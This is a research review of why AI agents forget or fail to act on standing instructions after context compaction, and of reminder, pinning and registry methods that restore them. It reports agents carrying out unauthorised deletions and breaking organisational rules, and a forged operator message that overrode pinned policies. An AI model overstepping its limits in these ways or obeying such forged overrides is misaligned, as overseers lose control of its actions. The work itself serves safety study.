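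Salle and colleagues studied 44 coding sessions between people and Claude Code in which compaction had occurred. They used a language model to extract 269 user instructions that still applied when compaction occurred. The next summary preserved 81% of them. It lost only 6% of the instructions about what to build, but 36% of those about how to work and 37% of those about what to leave alone.

Process instructions in this study include requests to pause for review between phases, so all three of the engineer's duties would probably belong to this group. The estimate is based on 39 instructions, 14 of which disappeared. When a second model graded the same summaries more strictly, the overall loss was 24.5% instead of 19%, but instructions about what to build were still lost least often. Losing process instructions may have consequences, since agents violated four of the seven dropped ones that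 came up again, compared with three of the 19 preserved ones.

Wang and colleagues also report that process rules fared worst, but they use the term differently, for rules such as always searching the web before answering. They class a request to wait for approval as an action rule. Action rules did no better than process rules in several of their tests, and no type of rule did well.

An instruction's position in the record also affects whether it survives compaction. In records of agents using tools, gpt-oss-120b with the Pi prompt kept 36% of the rules from the first user message, 57% of those from the middle and 80% of those from the last message before compaction. Wang and colleagues attribute this to the distance between the rule and the request for a summary. When they halved the length of the record, retention of the earliest rules rose to 59%, while retention of the latest hardly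 changed. People usually give deferred duties at the start, where retention was lowest.

Stronger wording helped somewhat. Adding "This is an important constraint" to a rule with no stated duration raised retention from 24% to 38% for the same model and prompt. Stating instead that the rule applied for the rest of the session raised it to 36%. Doing both raised it to 37%, about the same as either change alone.

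How a rule reaches an agent can matter more than how it is worded. Many harnesses don't compact the system message, which holds the developer's standing instructions. When Chen put an organisational rule there, compaction caused no additional violations. Compaction raised violations by 50 points when the same rule came as a user's instruction, by 45 points when it came from the agent's memory, and by 33 points when it came as tool output. A memory entry evidently gives no protection if the harness summarises it along with everything else.

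### Losses over repeated compactions

An overnight job may go through many compactions. At the lowest threshold Salle and colleagues tested, Claude Opus 4.6 compacted its context about five times on average, GPT-5.4 about 15 times and GPT-5.3-Codex about 28 times. Each new summary draws on the previous one, so a rule left out of one summary is usually missing from later ones too.

On ProgramBench, the first summary was missing an average of 0.92 of the three rules, the tenth 1.93 and the thirtieth 2.65. Part of this rise may come from the mix of models, since the later averages depend mostly on models that compact often, and those models also wrote the summaries that lost the most rules. Chen's results support a real cumulative effect, with violations rising from 0% without compaction to 78% after four rounds.

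Moderate losses can build up quickly. If each compaction independently had a 36% chance of removing a surviving process instruction, the instruction would have a 64% chance of surviving one compaction, 41% of surviving two and 26% of surviving three. These figures are only illustrative, because real losses are unlikely to be independent. For example, a rule with a clear place in the first summary may be easy to copy into the second.

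Developers can reduce the number of compactions by waiting until the context is nearly full, but each summary then covers more text. In Wang and colleagues' tests on records of agents using tools, retention reached about 90% at 10,000 tokens and fell as the records grew. They tested only single compactions, so their results don't show whether many small ones would preserve a rule better than a few large ones.

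The harm from shorter summaries is clearer. When Chen cut the length limit from 300 words to 15, the share of summaries that kept the rule fell from 88% to 23%, and violations rose from 7% to 28%. Fifteen words is an extreme limit, barely enough to state one rule.

### Why the estimates range from 17% to 81%

Wang and colleagues report that an average of 17% of rules survived compaction in their test suite, while Salle and colleagues found that 81% survived in real sessions. Each figure averages over very different conditions, so neither describes compaction in general.

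| Test | Rules tested | Share kept |
|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues, test suite | 15 invented rules at the start of long records | 17% on average |
| Chen, rechecked runs | Nine organisational and safety rules | 22% |
| Wang and colleagues, inbox | One instruction to wait for approval | 25% |
| Wang and colleagues, coding issues | 126 constraints from real bug reports and requests | 29% at best |
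| Salle and colleagues, ProgramBench | Three rules against cheating, first compaction | About 69% |
| Salle and colleagues, real sessions | 269 instructions from users | 81% |

The 17% average includes two methods that don't use a language model to summarise. One kept only the five most recent turns, the other deleted individual words, and both lost almost every rule. Without them, the average across the published results is about 23%. Salle and colleagues point out that most of the remaining summarisers were fairly small open models. In the real sessions, by contrast, Claude Code wrote the summaries.

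The records differed too. To fill 100,000 tokens of chat, Wang and colleagues joined an average of 128 separate conversations and added a rule to the first message. A model summarising such a record could reasonably treat a preference from the first conversation as out of date. In the real sessions, the instructions concerned the current task, and the researchers had selected those that still applied. This difference is only part of the explanation, because Wang and colleagues chose conversations on similar topics and also found low retention in web research records that they had not joined together.

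The kind of instruction also matters. More than a third of the instructions in the real sessions described what to build, and a summary has to include much of that information for the work to continue. The judges' different standards widened the gap further. The judge for the real sessions accepted a summary that clearly implied the instruction, while Wang and colleagues' judge looked for a stated instruction or requirement. A description of a half-built feature can imply what the user wanted, but a description of copied tables doesn't imply that the agent must ask before deleting them.

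For the engineer's duties, the most relevant figures are therefore the 25% from the inbox experiment and the 64% for process instructions in real sessions. The inbox experiment used a weaker model and a single instruction, while the real-session figure comes from a stronger system but only one compaction. An overnight job could do better than both with a good summariser, or worse than both after many compactions.

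### How this differs from human forgetting

The students in the first red-screen experiment could all write down the rule afterward, so they had remembered the instruction but failed to act on it at the right time. An agent whose summary has dropped a rule could not state it, because the rule is no longer in its context. Psychologists would call this a loss of retrospective memory, and the agent misses the action as a result.

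A closer human comparison is a handover between shifts. The outgoing nurse's notes list the medicines she has given and the tests still to come, but leave out the doctor's request for a call before the next dose. The incoming nurse doesn't call because she never knew about the request, not because she forgot it. An agent after compaction is in her position, even if the same model wrote the notes.

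The cause of the loss also differs. Students still knew the rule after the trip to the folder, but a few minutes of long tool outputs can fill an agent's context window and trigger a compaction that deletes the rule.

An agent's forgetting may more closely resemble a person's when the duty is to report a failed backup. Just as a student could know the rule but lose track of the red screen, a summary can keep the instruction to report failures but omit that a backup failed at 1:10. The agent could then state its duty correctly and still send no report at 2:30. Chen, Wang and colleagues, and Salle and colleagues all measured whether standing rules survived compaction, so their retention figures don't show how often an agent loses the event that triggered a duty.

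## How agents notice that a duty has fallen due

At 2:30, an agent may have both the engineer's rule about failed backups and the line recording the 1:10 failure in its context and still not send a report. The agent also has to recognise that the duty has fallen due, and how hard that is depends largely on where the trigger appears. When the trigger is a deletion, the agent can see it in the command it is writing. To know that it is two o'clock, the agent has to check a clock. A failed backup is in view if the backup program prints an error, but if the program writes its errors to a separate log, the agent has to decide to open the log.

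*Dual pathways to prospective remembering* (McDaniel, Umanath and colleagues, 2015) describes two ways people notice their cues, monitoring and spontaneous retrieval. Someone who monitors keeps looking out for the cue, which takes attention and often slows their other work. In spontaneous retrieval, the cue itself brings the intention to mind. This works best when the ongoing task already directs attention to the feature that defines the cue. For example, someone sorting real words from nonsense will readily notice the word "rake" but may overlook that a word begins with r, because the task depends on meanings rather than first letters.

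Remembering to act at a certain time relies on monitoring, according to the review *Improving children's ability to remember intentions*. Valdez and Bugg (2026), in *Is Prospective Memory Monitoring Governed by Dual Processes*, describe how people monitor more closely where they expect a cue and less closely elsewhere.

A language model can't monitor anything while a tool runs. At each step, it can use a tool call to check the clock or the log, or it can rely on the text already in its context. These options only loosely resemble the two human processes, but the trade-off is similar, because checking uses resources and waiting for a cue fails if the cue never appears.

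### A simulated week

PM-Bench, the test that Liu and Gabriel published in July 2026, includes triggers of all three kinds. They adapted it from Virtual Week, a board game that psychologists use to study prospective memory. An agent works through seven simulated days in 80 steps. At each step it reads a short scene, chooses one of three ordinary activities, such as pouring coffee, and may also carry out delayed tasks from a menu. The menu mixes pending tasks with decoys, and there are 74 decoys over the week.

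Before it acts, the agent can query 11 channels, including the clock, email, an appointment portal and a shipment tracker. It sees a channel's contents only when it queries that channel. Seven tasks come up on one day and fall due on a later one. Another 11 events cancel, reschedule or change a task. In one case, the agent must pick up a replacement filter when the hardware counter clears, but a later message tells it to wait for a follow-up text instead. Collecting the filter when the counter clears is then an error. Liu and Gabriel confirmed that a player who checked every necessary channel could complete all the tasks on time.

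Scoring has to penalise both missed tasks and unnecessary actions. Precision is the share of the agent's chosen actions that were due, and recall is the share of due actions that it chose. With TP for due actions chosen, FP for false alarms and FN for misses, the combined score is

F1 = 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN).

Suppose three tasks are due: sending a budget note, answering a message about a moved call, and checking in with a manager. An agent that sends the note and does one irrelevant thing has a precision of 1/2, a recall of 1/3 and an F1 of 2/(2 + 1 + 2), or 40%. An agent that does the first two tasks and nothing else scores 80%. If the agent selects every entry on a ten-item menu, its recall is perfect, but its F1 is only 46%. F1 gives misses and false alarms equal weight, which suits errands better than deletions, where failing to ask first can do far more harm than asking unnecessarily.

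### Where agents missed their tasks

Eight models without added memory or reminders averaged an F1 of 60.0%. GPT-5.3-Codex scored highest at 78.9%, then Mistral Large at 75.3% and GPT-5.4 at 72.5%, while the small Qwen3-8B scored 42.0%. Each model went through the same week only once, so differences of a few points between models mean little.

The paper's abstract misleadingly presents 65.1% as the score of a GPT-5.4 agent and the best result overall. In the tables, 65.1% is the average score of all eight models in a setup where agents could switch on a periodic prompt to check their channels. GPT-5.4 scored 79.1% in that setup, the highest score in the study.

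The location of the trigger made an enormous difference to the unaided agents:

| Where the trigger appeared | Scored tasks | Carried out on time |
|---|---|---|
| In the scene | 42 | about 79% |
| On the clock | 24 | 46% |
| In another channel | 15 | about 3% |

Liu and Gabriel report the clock figure directly. The other two rates follow from their published totals, and the last is 4 successes in 120 attempts. The agents rarely looked, making 106 queries in 640 steps, or about 13 per simulated week, although 39 tasks each week depended on the clock or another channel. In one run, GPT-5.4 missed a task because it never opened the channel containing the notice that a library book was ready.

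Making more queries didn't solve the problem. In another setup, three helper agents proposed queries and a coordinator decided what to do. They made 1,661 queries across the eight models but carried out only 5% of the tasks in channels other than the clock. Their success on tasks with a cue in the scene fell to 45%. Agents therefore also have trouble turning what they find into the right action, and extra information may make this harder.

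Agents succeeded on 25 of 56 tasks carried over from an earlier day (44.6%). In a typical failure, GPT-5.4 reached a step with two tasks, did the one with an obvious cue, and dropped the one from a previous day. Agents also succeeded on only 37.5% of tasks affected by a change of plan.

### Telling the time

Newer models differ greatly in how well they keep track of time. Ofengenden and Andriushchenko (2026), in *AgentTime*, told agents to work on a task for a set period, from about a minute to 60 hours. All the agents could check a clock. GPT-6 Astra finished within 5% of the requested time in 63% of runs, GPT-5.6 Sol in 39% and Claude Fable 5.1 in 4%. In one run, Fable had 75 seconds to answer a question. It reasoned for ten minutes before it first looked at the clock, and answered after 15 minutes.

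The researchers also asked agents how long a finished run had taken. When the record contained timestamps, Sol's estimates were typically off by a factor of 1.07. Without timestamps or other clues to the time, the factor rose to 5.4 for Sol and about 2.6 for Astra and Fable. Much of the error came from short exam questions, and on the remaining tasks the factors were between 1.4 and 2.0. Even a factor of 1.4 would matter for a check-in every two hours, because when an agent believed two hours had passed, the true figure could be anywhere from about 1 hour 26 minutes to 2 hours 48 minutes.

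An agent could be good at working for a set period and bad at sending messages at intervals, but both tasks require it to check a clock in time.

An agent also has to judge when something it has already checked may have changed. In *Your LLM Agents are Temporally Blind*, Cheng, Soltani Moakhar and colleagues (2025) wrote conversations in which an agent had looked something up, then varied the time before the user's next question. Human judges decided whether the agent should look again. On a scale where random guessing scores 50%, the models' agreement with the judges was about 50% without timestamps, and no model exceeded 65% with them. An agent that finds no errors in the backup log at one o'clock has to make the same kind of judgement, realising by 2:30 that its information is out of date.

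Those models are now old, but current ones still make mistakes with timed actions. *Words to World* (2026) tested agents in a simulated home that kept changing while they worked. Claude Opus 5 met every timing requirement in 10 of 15 tasks, and GPT-6 Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol each did so in 8.

### Remembering a fact but not using it

When an agent misses a task, its PM-Bench score doesn't show whether it forgot the instruction or failed to connect it with the cue. *TriggerBench* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) separates these possibilities. In one example, a user mentions putting a cello in the trunk of a taxi, talks about other things and later says "I've arrived." A good reply includes a reminder about the cello. To test recall alone, the benchmark ends the same kind of conversation with a direct question, such as where the cello is. It contains 1,265 tasks that call for noticing and 440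 matched questions that call for recall.

GPT-4o answered at least 98% of the direct questions correctly in conversations of up to 100,000 tokens. It gave the reminder unprompted over 90% of the time when the conversation contained only the original remark and the trigger, but under 40% of the time at 100,000 tokens. A version of Qwen3 that reasons before it answers fell from 96% to 44%. Like the students who could write down the slash-key rule after failing to press the key, these models had the information but often didn't use it when the cue appeared.

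Performance on one group of tasks held up much better, at about 90% even at 100,000 tokens. In these tasks, the trigger repeated words from the original statement, as when a user who has set a $50 limit on takeaway orders later places an order. Shared wording may not be the whole explanation, because the groups of tasks differed in other ways too. If it does help, the result resembles the "rake" example, where the cue also closely matches what the person has stored. It would also make the engineer's duty to confirm easier to notice, since her rule and the agent's command both mention deleting a table.

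Zhang and colleagues also tested conversations in which the user added an unrelated request, such as one for a restaurant recommendation, to the message with the trigger. In other conversations, the problem had already gone away, for example because the driver had mentioned the cello, so the model should have said nothing about it. The table shows the share of correct responses in conversations of about 2,500 tokens.

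| Model | Trigger alone | Trigger with another request | No reminder needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 63% | 22% | 83% |
| GPT-4.1 | 73% | 37% | 77% |
| GPT-5.2, no reasoning | 90% | 65% | 43% |
| GPT-5.2, high reasoning | 98% | 92% | 44% |

The extra request lowered GPT-4o's success by about 41 points, although the trigger's wording stayed the same. GPT-5.2 with high reasoning lost only 7 points, but it also gave unnecessary reminders in more than half of the cases where it should have stayed silent, so part of its success came from a general tendency to give reminders. An assistant that mentions a cello twice does little harm, but an agent with the same tendency would wake the engineer over backups that had already succeeded on a second attempt.

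These results probably understate how well agents handle explicit duties, because the users in the main test never asked for a reminder and the models had to infer that one would help. When the researchers added a request such as "give me a heads-up", GPT-4.1's success on tasks like the cello example rose from 57% to 100%, and at 40,000 tokens from 32% to 81%. The engineer's duties are explicit, so the higher figures are the better guide. Even when asked for a reminder, however, GPT-4.1 succeeded only 41% of the time at 40,000 tokens when the trigger came with another request.

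Hard work before the trigger also seemed to make the model less likely to give the reminder. Zhang and colleagues placed a competition mathematics problem between the original remark and the trigger, and kept the model's full reasoning in its context. The model gave the reminder about 76% of the time after short solutions of some 3,000 tokens, and about 40% of the time after solutions of some 50,000. Among solutions of 30,000 to 50,000 tokens, it gave the reminder 47% of the time after solving the problem and 38% after failing. The researchers take this as evidence that a model struggling with a problem has less capacity to spare. However, that comparison is based on 272 and 143 runs, and a simple calculation puts the difference just short of the usual threshold for significance, while the effect of length is much clearer.

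### Keeping a list of pending intentions

Several systems from late 2026 store intentions separately and check them at every step. The simplest to follow is in Zhao and Wu's *Making Prospective Memory SLM-Shaped* (2026). Each record in their store has a trigger, an action and a status, which is pending, done or cancelled. At each step, a language model adds new intentions and changes any that the latest message affects. Ordinary code then selects the intentions that could be due. If one of these depends on a hidden channel, the model can query that channel before it chooses what to do. The code marks completed actions as done.

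Zhao and Wu tested the store on the PM-Bench week.

| Model | F1 without the store | F1 with the store |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-Chat | 67.7% | 82.9% |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 57.4% | 70.1% |
| Qwen3-8B | 39.8% | 57.2% |
| Gemma-E2B | 4.2% | 66.2% |

DeepSeek went from missing four of the seven tasks carried over from earlier days to missing none, while its false alarms rose only from five to seven. Qwen3.5-4B's false alarms rose more, from 15 to 31. General-purpose memory systems, which retrieve past notes that resemble the current situation, lowered DeepSeek's score to between 46.5% and 58.3%. A note can closely resemble the current situation when its task isn't due, and a note about taking medicine at nine contains nothing that resembles the situation at nine o'clock.

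The store greatly improves on the same models without it, but Zhao and Wu overstate their lead over earlier work. They treat 65.1% as the best published result and conclude that their small models surpass it. GPT-5.4 actually scored 79.1%, which reduces DeepSeek's lead from about 18 points to about 4 and leaves all the small models well behind. They also tested the store only on this one simulated week, whose neatly labelled days, times and channels suit the store's rules well.

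Bei and colleagues focus more on the decision to act. For each possibly relevant intention, a model compares the original request with the latest observation and decides whether to act, wait or look for a missing fact. It can also conclude that someone has already fulfilled or withdrawn the request. Across five models, the average F1 on PM-Bench rose from 47.9% without a memory system to 73.2% with their method. GPT-4o carried out 59% of its tasks on time, up from 40%, and its false alarms also fell, from 19 to 5.

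For two Claude models, the system also learned from the evaluator's feedback after each simulated day, which the competing systems did not receive. Its average lead over the strongest competitor was 3.9 points with that feedback and 1.9 points in repeated runs on three models without it.

In another test, the researchers emptied the stored list of pending intentions at each new event, and F1 fell by only about two points on each of the two models they tested. Cutting the links between intentions and the messages behind them lowered Claude Haiku 4.5's score by 8.5 points and more than doubled its false alarms. The acting model may have needed the list so little because it could still read earlier messages in its context. The list could matter far more after compaction has removed those messages.

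A third design predicts what should trigger a memory at the time it stores that memory. *ProMemAgent* (Xu, He and colleagues, 2026) studied needs that a user never states, using descriptions of what a wearable device might see and hear. If a user runs out of oat milk, the system records situations and times in which that fact might matter, such as passing a grocery store, and later compares the current situation with these cues. Its F1 was 75.2%, compared with 65.5% for GPT-5.4 reading the entire history. GPT-5.4 caught more of the real opportunities (77% against 67%), but it offered help in 24% of cases that called for none, compared with 4% for the new system. The new system's F1 fell to 46.8% without the prepared situations and to 67.3% without the prepared times. Xu and colleagues had trained their model on other scenarios from the same benchmark, which gave it an advantage over GPT-5.4.

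### The backup report and the check-in

These benchmarks mostly test errands, household tasks and friendly reminders. TriggerBench comes closest to testing a safety duty, with 48 programming scenarios, some of which require the model to warn that a developer has left a security check switched off. None of the benchmarks measures how often an agent reports a failed backup or asks before deleting something. Their results help show which of the engineer's triggers are easy to miss, but they don't predict how often an agent would miss them.

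The backup report may be one of the easier duties to notice or one of the hardest, depending on how she set up the job. If each failure appears in the output of the copying command, the agent will see it without looking for it, and the word "failed" matches her rule. If failures go to a separate log, the duty resembles the hidden-channel tasks that unaided agents almost never completed. Her instruction implies that the agent should check the log, but the PM-Bench tasks included similar hints. In one, the agent was told to finish a form "when the portal posts it" and still had to think of opening the portal.

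The trigger also has two parts, the failure at 1:10 and the end of the stage eighty minutes later, and the agent has to connect them just as the next stage becomes available. That combines a delay with a competing task, and models did badly on both. An agent that writes "report the failed backup when this stage ends" as soon as it sees the error has an easier job at 2:30, because it already has a specific intention tied to the end of the stage.

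The check-in depends on the clock. If the agent had the 46% success rate of the clock tasks in PM-Bench and each check-in were independent, it would send all four messages on only about one night in twenty. It could do much better if every tool result carried the time, because the agent would then see the trigger. But the agent, or the code that manages its list, would still have to compare the current time with the time of the last message and treat the check-in as due if more than two hours had passed. In PM-Bench, every scheduled task falls due at a time when the agent has a step, but in the database job a long copy can run past two o'clock, and a rule that required an exact match would then skip the check-in.

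## What reminders repair in agents

The overnight agent may need a reminder for any of three reasons. Compaction may have deleted the engineer's rule, the agent may fail to follow the rule even though it is still in the context, or two o'clock may pass without the agent checking the time. The agent lacks something different in each case, so it helps to sort reminders by what they supply.

A bare signal, such as the blue dot or the words "Remember your instructions", shows only that something is pending. A text reminder states the duty itself, such as "ask before deleting any table". A due notice states that it is time to act, such as "it is 2:00 and the last check-in was at midnight". One message can combine these types. If a harness quotes the engineer's rule just as the agent is about to delete a table, the message both states the duty and shows that it is due.

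### Why a signal can't restore a deleted rule

The blue dot helped because students could recall the rule about the slash key. After compaction, an agent has only the summary and whatever the harness adds to it.

The sample summary of the migration lists only one constraint, which is to keep the original column names. If the harness then adds "remember to follow all of the user's constraints", the agent can comply fully by keeping those names. Nothing in its context connects the reminder with deleting tables.

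Chen's *Governance Decay* tests a prompt with this limitation, though its purpose was different. The prompt followed Spotlighting, a defence that marks the material an agent takes in as data so that the agent won't obey commands hidden in it. Marking the surviving text can't restore a rule that the summary left out. Agents broke company rules in 43% of runs with this prompt and in 40% with no defence.

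A signal could still work if the rule is in a file that the agent can open, as long as the agent opens it. *Delivery, Not Storage* (2026) suggests that this step is a weak point. It describes coding agents with a store of notes and tools for reading it. In one run, the store held four notes relevant to the task and the instruction files told the agent about its memory, yet the agent made no memory calls in 114 turns. When the harness inserted material from the same notes into the context, agents used it. One opened all three of the listed notes within seconds and later replaced one that was out of date.

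The study covered only a few runs, and all 12 that the researchers graded passed their tests, so it doesn't show that the notes improved the code. But it does show that storing a note isn't the same as reminding an agent of it. Salle and colleagues tried a related idea on their long benchmarks. They saved the whole record to a file before each compaction so that nothing was permanently lost, but this didn't consistently beat an ordinary summary. They compared benchmark scores rather than obedience to rules, but the result is another reason not to assume that an agent will look up what it has lost.

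### Putting the text back

The simplest text reminder repeats the instruction after compaction. Wang and colleagues reran the inbox experiment from the same summaries, with the scripted user repeating the instruction not to act without permission. Sessions with an unauthorised deletion fell from 30 to 13 out of 100.

That brought the agents' rate close to the 8% seen when the summary itself had kept the instruction. The samples are too small to distinguish 8% from 13%.

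Chen tested a more systematic method called pinning. The harness copies each rule into a protected store that compaction can't touch, restores it word for word after every compaction, and checks that it is still there. Pinning reduced violations from 30% to 0% across seven models and 189 runs. In a set of 270 runs on five models, the rate was again 0%, with a margin of error up to 1.4%. The pinned rule took up about 47 tokens, less than half a percent of a 10,000-token record.

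A reminder that made agents refuse everything would also produce no violations, so Chen gave three models requests that the rules allowed, such as emailing a colleague inside the company or buying something under the spending limit. The models completed 99% of these requests with the rule pinned and 90% with the rule in an ordinary, uncompacted record. Each figure comes from 84 runs, so the difference is about seven runs. The results show no sign that pinning made the models overcautious, and they suggest that a clearly stated rule may help agents see what is permitted as well as what is forbidden.

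Pinning requires the harness to identify which sentences are rules. Wang and colleagues used a small model, Qwen3.5-9B, to check each user message as it arrived for lasting instructions, meaning those that would still apply if the user asked about something unrelated several messages later. The model rewrote each one as a single sentence and added it to a registry, which the harness placed after the summary at compaction. The registry captured 90 to 95% of the rules, depending on the type of record.

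The researchers measured compliance by giving an agent a request and two possible responses, only one of which followed the rule, so guessing would score 50%.

| Type of record | No rule given | Rule in the full record | After compaction | After compaction, with registry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tool use | 46% | 65% | 54% | 96% |
| Web research | 49% | 71% | 54% | 96% |
| Chat | 51% | 59% | 54% | 93% |

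The 54% after compaction is barely better than guessing, so most rules had almost no influence on the choice before the repair.

More surprisingly, agents followed the rule far more often with a summary and a registry than with the full record, where the rule still appeared about 100,000 tokens earlier. The registry therefore restored the deleted rule and also moved it to the end of the context, just before the request, where the model was more likely to follow it.

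The test with free responses had a similar result. Compliance was 32% after compaction and 99.7% when the researchers added the rule after the summary. The researchers inserted the rule themselves instead of relying on the small model to find it, so the 99.7% measures compliance when the reminder contains the right rule.

Some duties' rules are harder to find than others. The registry captured 97% of preferences, such as using metric units, but 88% of rules about actions, such as waiting for approval before running a command. In records of tool use, it captured 90% of action rules. If each of the engineer's three duties independently had a 90% chance of entering the registry, all three would enter it 73% of the time.

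Her duty to report a failed backup might fare worse. The small model discards instructions that seem to concern only the current task, and it could easily classify "report any failed backup when the stage ends" as one. It also looks for rules only in the user's messages, so the registry would never record the failure at 1:10, which appears in a tool's output.

Simpler ways to keep the text have had mixed results. Wang and colleagues added a sentence to Anthropic's summarising prompt telling the model to preserve every lasting constraint. On long chats, retention rose from 1% to 25% for one summariser and from 3% to 38% for another, still far below the registry's 90%. Users can also repeat a rule during the conversation. Retention rose quickly over the first ten repetitions but had levelled off by about thirty. Chen found that a harness that always keeps the oldest messages word for word had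 no violations, because one of those messages contained the rule. This works well for instructions given at the start but does not protect rules added later.

### Why some repairs look complete and others partial

Pinning removed every violation, while restating the instruction in the inbox experiment removed a little over half. Chen's use of word-for-word text doesn't obviously explain the difference, because Wang and colleagues also repeated the original instruction, and the tests differed in more important ways.

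One difference is the number of chances to fail. Chen's agents got a single forbidden request and made a single tool call. The inbox agent had to work through the rest of a mailbox, and a session counted as a failure if it deleted even one email. Suppose a reminder cuts the risk of a violation to 0.5% at each step. A study with 189 single-step runs would have no violations about 39% of the time. Over 28 steps, the same risk would lead to at least one violation in 13% of sessions. The 28 steps are only illustrative, but equally good reminders can produce a 0% result on single requests and a 13% result on long sessions.

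The reminders also differed in how soon they came before the decision. In Chen's tests and in the registry test, the rule came shortly before it. In the inbox experiment, the user restated the rule once, in the first message after compaction, and the agent could then add tens of thousands of tokens of email to its context before the session ended. During a long job, even a restored rule can end up far back in the context. The engineer's agent, for example, might not reach its first deletion until hours after the last compaction.

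The rest of the context differed too. A summary that describes the job as deleting promotional emails works against a reminder to wait for permission. The inbox agent also ran on gpt-oss-120b, an open model that wasn't among the seven Chen tested. Some of the 13 failures came from agents that acted while the instruction was still visible to them, and another reminder may not fix that.

Pinning a rule did not always prevent violations when something in the context challenged it. Without such a challenge, Chen saw no violations in 60 runs even when the rule was pinned among 15 others, which suggests that engineers can pin several duties at once. But when a recent message posed as an update from the system's operator and said it replaced the pinned policies, agents broke the rule in 17% of runs. Adding a label that said no conversation or tool output could override the pin reduced this to 10%,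 a difference of about four runs. Chen's explanation is that the model receives both the real rule and the forged update as text, so it has no reliable way to tell which one has authority.

The same limitation affects legitimate changes to a rule. If the engineer exempts the temporary tables from her approval rule at eleven, the harness has to update the pinned copy. Otherwise, the harness will restore the old rule at every compaction, and the agent may keep waking her about tables she has already exempted.

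### Rules that are still in the context

When the agent can still read the rule, a reminder only has to increase the rule's influence on what the agent does. After a long gap in Shen and colleagues' experiment, repeating the rule in the new request cut GPT-5.5's unsafe completions from 12.4% to 1.0%.

Mittal reports an equally strong effect for formatting rules. When models had to do a second task, they followed the rule in 67 to 88% of responses. Adding what Mittal calls a reminder raised this to 90 to 100%, often higher than with no second task.

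But the new prompts did more than add a reminder. They put the formatting rule at the top under the heading "IMPORTANT FORMATTING INSTRUCTION" and ended by telling the model to remember all the formatting instructions above. Mittal acknowledges that the experiment can't separate the effects of these two changes. The new prompts also dropped the piece of writing that the original prompts had requested alongside the added task. With one arithmetic problem, the average response shrank from 624 tokens to 317.

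This may explain much of the improvement. In the rap-song example, dropping the song would leave only one place for "Peace!". It would also explain how reminded models could do better than models with no second task, which still had to write the song.

Another of Mittal's experiments tests the effect of the closing sentence alone. Each prompt listed one, two, three or five formatting rules, with up to three arithmetic problems, and either included the sentence or left it out. The sentence raised the share of responses that followed every rule from 77.0% to 82.8% for o4-mini, from 77.5% to 79.2% for DeepSeek and from 91.7% to 94.2% for Llama. It appeared to do harm in some combinations. With five rules and one problem, DeepSeek's rate fell from 70% to 40%, but each figure comes from ten prompts, so the difference is three responses.

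The closing sentence refers to the rules without stating any of them, so its effect of about two to six points is the better estimate of what a signal alone adds when the rules' text is still available. The experiment left out rules about exact closing phrases, which had been among the easiest to miss, so a signal might help more with those. Mittal recommends separate reminders for each rule, which fits Chen's result with the 15 distractors, where the pinned text stated every rule.

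Task accuracy was sometimes lower in the reminder format than with prompts that had neither a rule nor a reminder. On multiple-choice questions, it fell from 82.2% to 76.5% for o4-mini, from 77.8% to 68.4% for DeepSeek and from 81.1% to 71.3% for Llama, while accuracy on trivia hardly changed. Following the formatting rule could account for the whole drop, so we can't tell from these figures whether adding a reminder lowers accuracy more than the rule alone does.

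Gamage also recommends reminders and states in the abstract that re-injecting the rules restores compliance. The experiment didn't test this, because every version gave the policy only once. In the discussion section, Gamage presents restating the policy as a proposal.

The proposed timing is also doubtful. Gamage suggests repeating the rules at least every seven turns for Qwen 3.5 and every ten for Mistral Large 3, because compliance with the ban on bullet points falls below 50% at about those points. On that schedule, the agent would already be breaking the rule about half the time when it was reminded. These thresholds also match the runs without extra tool descriptions. With the descriptions, Qwen followed the ban in only 10% of runs at turn 5, three turns after reading it, so repeating the policy might not have helped much.

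Some developers have reached similar ideas through practice. *Building Effective AI Coding Agents for the Terminal* (2026) describes OpenDev, a coding agent whose standing instructions might tell it to run the tests after every edit. The agent does so for the first few turns and then stops, although the instruction is still there. OpenDev's harness therefore inserts a short message on a single topic just before the point where the agent tends to go wrong.

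In the developers' early experiments, agents followed these reminders noticeably more often when they were sent as user messages rather than system messages. The developers think this is because another system message no longer stands out after 40 turns. This is compatible with Chen's finding that a system message is the safest place for a rule, because that finding concerns whether the rule survives compaction. The engineer could keep the rule in the system message and send reminders as user messages.

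OpenDev also limits how often it repeats some reminders. If the agent doesn't respond, the harness lets it continue. This is sensible for a suggestion to rerun the tests, since endless repetition could trap the agent in a loop. But if the agent had a duty to get approval before a deletion, the limit would let it ignore the reminder and decide for itself whether to delete.

### Heartbeats and to-do lists

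Restoring or repeating a rule doesn't help an agent that fails to notice the time. To address this, Liu and Gabriel tested heartbeats in their simulated week. These are messages sent at regular intervals that list channels worth checking, such as the clock or the appointment portal. They never revealed whether anything was due. In one setup, the agent could switch the heartbeat on and choose an interval of 30 or 60 minutes. In two others, the harness switched it on automatically.

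The researchers also tested a to-do list that the agent rewrote at every step, noting the time or event that would make each task due. The table combines the results for eight models, each run through the week once. The column without Qwen3-8B and some of the rates for hidden channels are derived from the published figures.

| Setup | Average F1 | F1 without Qwen3-8B | False alarms | Clock tasks on time | Tasks in other hidden channels on time |
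|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No aid | 60.0% | 62.6% | 199 | 46% | 3% |
| Optional heartbeat | 65.1% | 64.1% | 178 | 55% | 10% |
| Heartbeat every 60 minutes | 56.6% | 58.6% | 422 | 55% | 11% |
| Heartbeat every 30 minutes | 57.8% | 60.4% | 489 | 60% | 16% |
| To-do list | 62.8% | 65.0% | 134 | 45% | 2% |

The optional heartbeat produced the largest average gain, 5.1 points, but most of that came from the smallest model, Qwen3-8B, whose score rose from 42.0% to 71.9%. The other seven models gained about 1.5 points on average, and three of them did worse. Qwen3-8B scored only 39.8% and 42.5% with the automatic heartbeats, so its higher score with the optional one may have been luck. The eight models together also made only 24 more queries with the optional heartbeat than without it, which seems too few to explain a large gain.

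With automatic heartbeats every 30 minutes, agents completed more of the clock tasks and five times as many of the tasks in other hidden channels, but they still missed 101 of the 120 chances in those other channels. False alarms more than doubled. Going by the published totals, the 30-minute heartbeat led to about 36 more tasks completed on time and 290 more false alarms over eight simulated weeks, or about eight false alarms for each extra success.

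Agents may have treated the heartbeat partly as a prompt to act, rather than only to check. It gave them a reason to suspect that a task was due without showing which one, and the menu always offered plausible candidates. The effect varied widely between models, though. Qwen3-14B lost 12.8 points with the 30-minute heartbeat, which accounts for most of the fall in the average, while Qwen3-32B gained 6.1.

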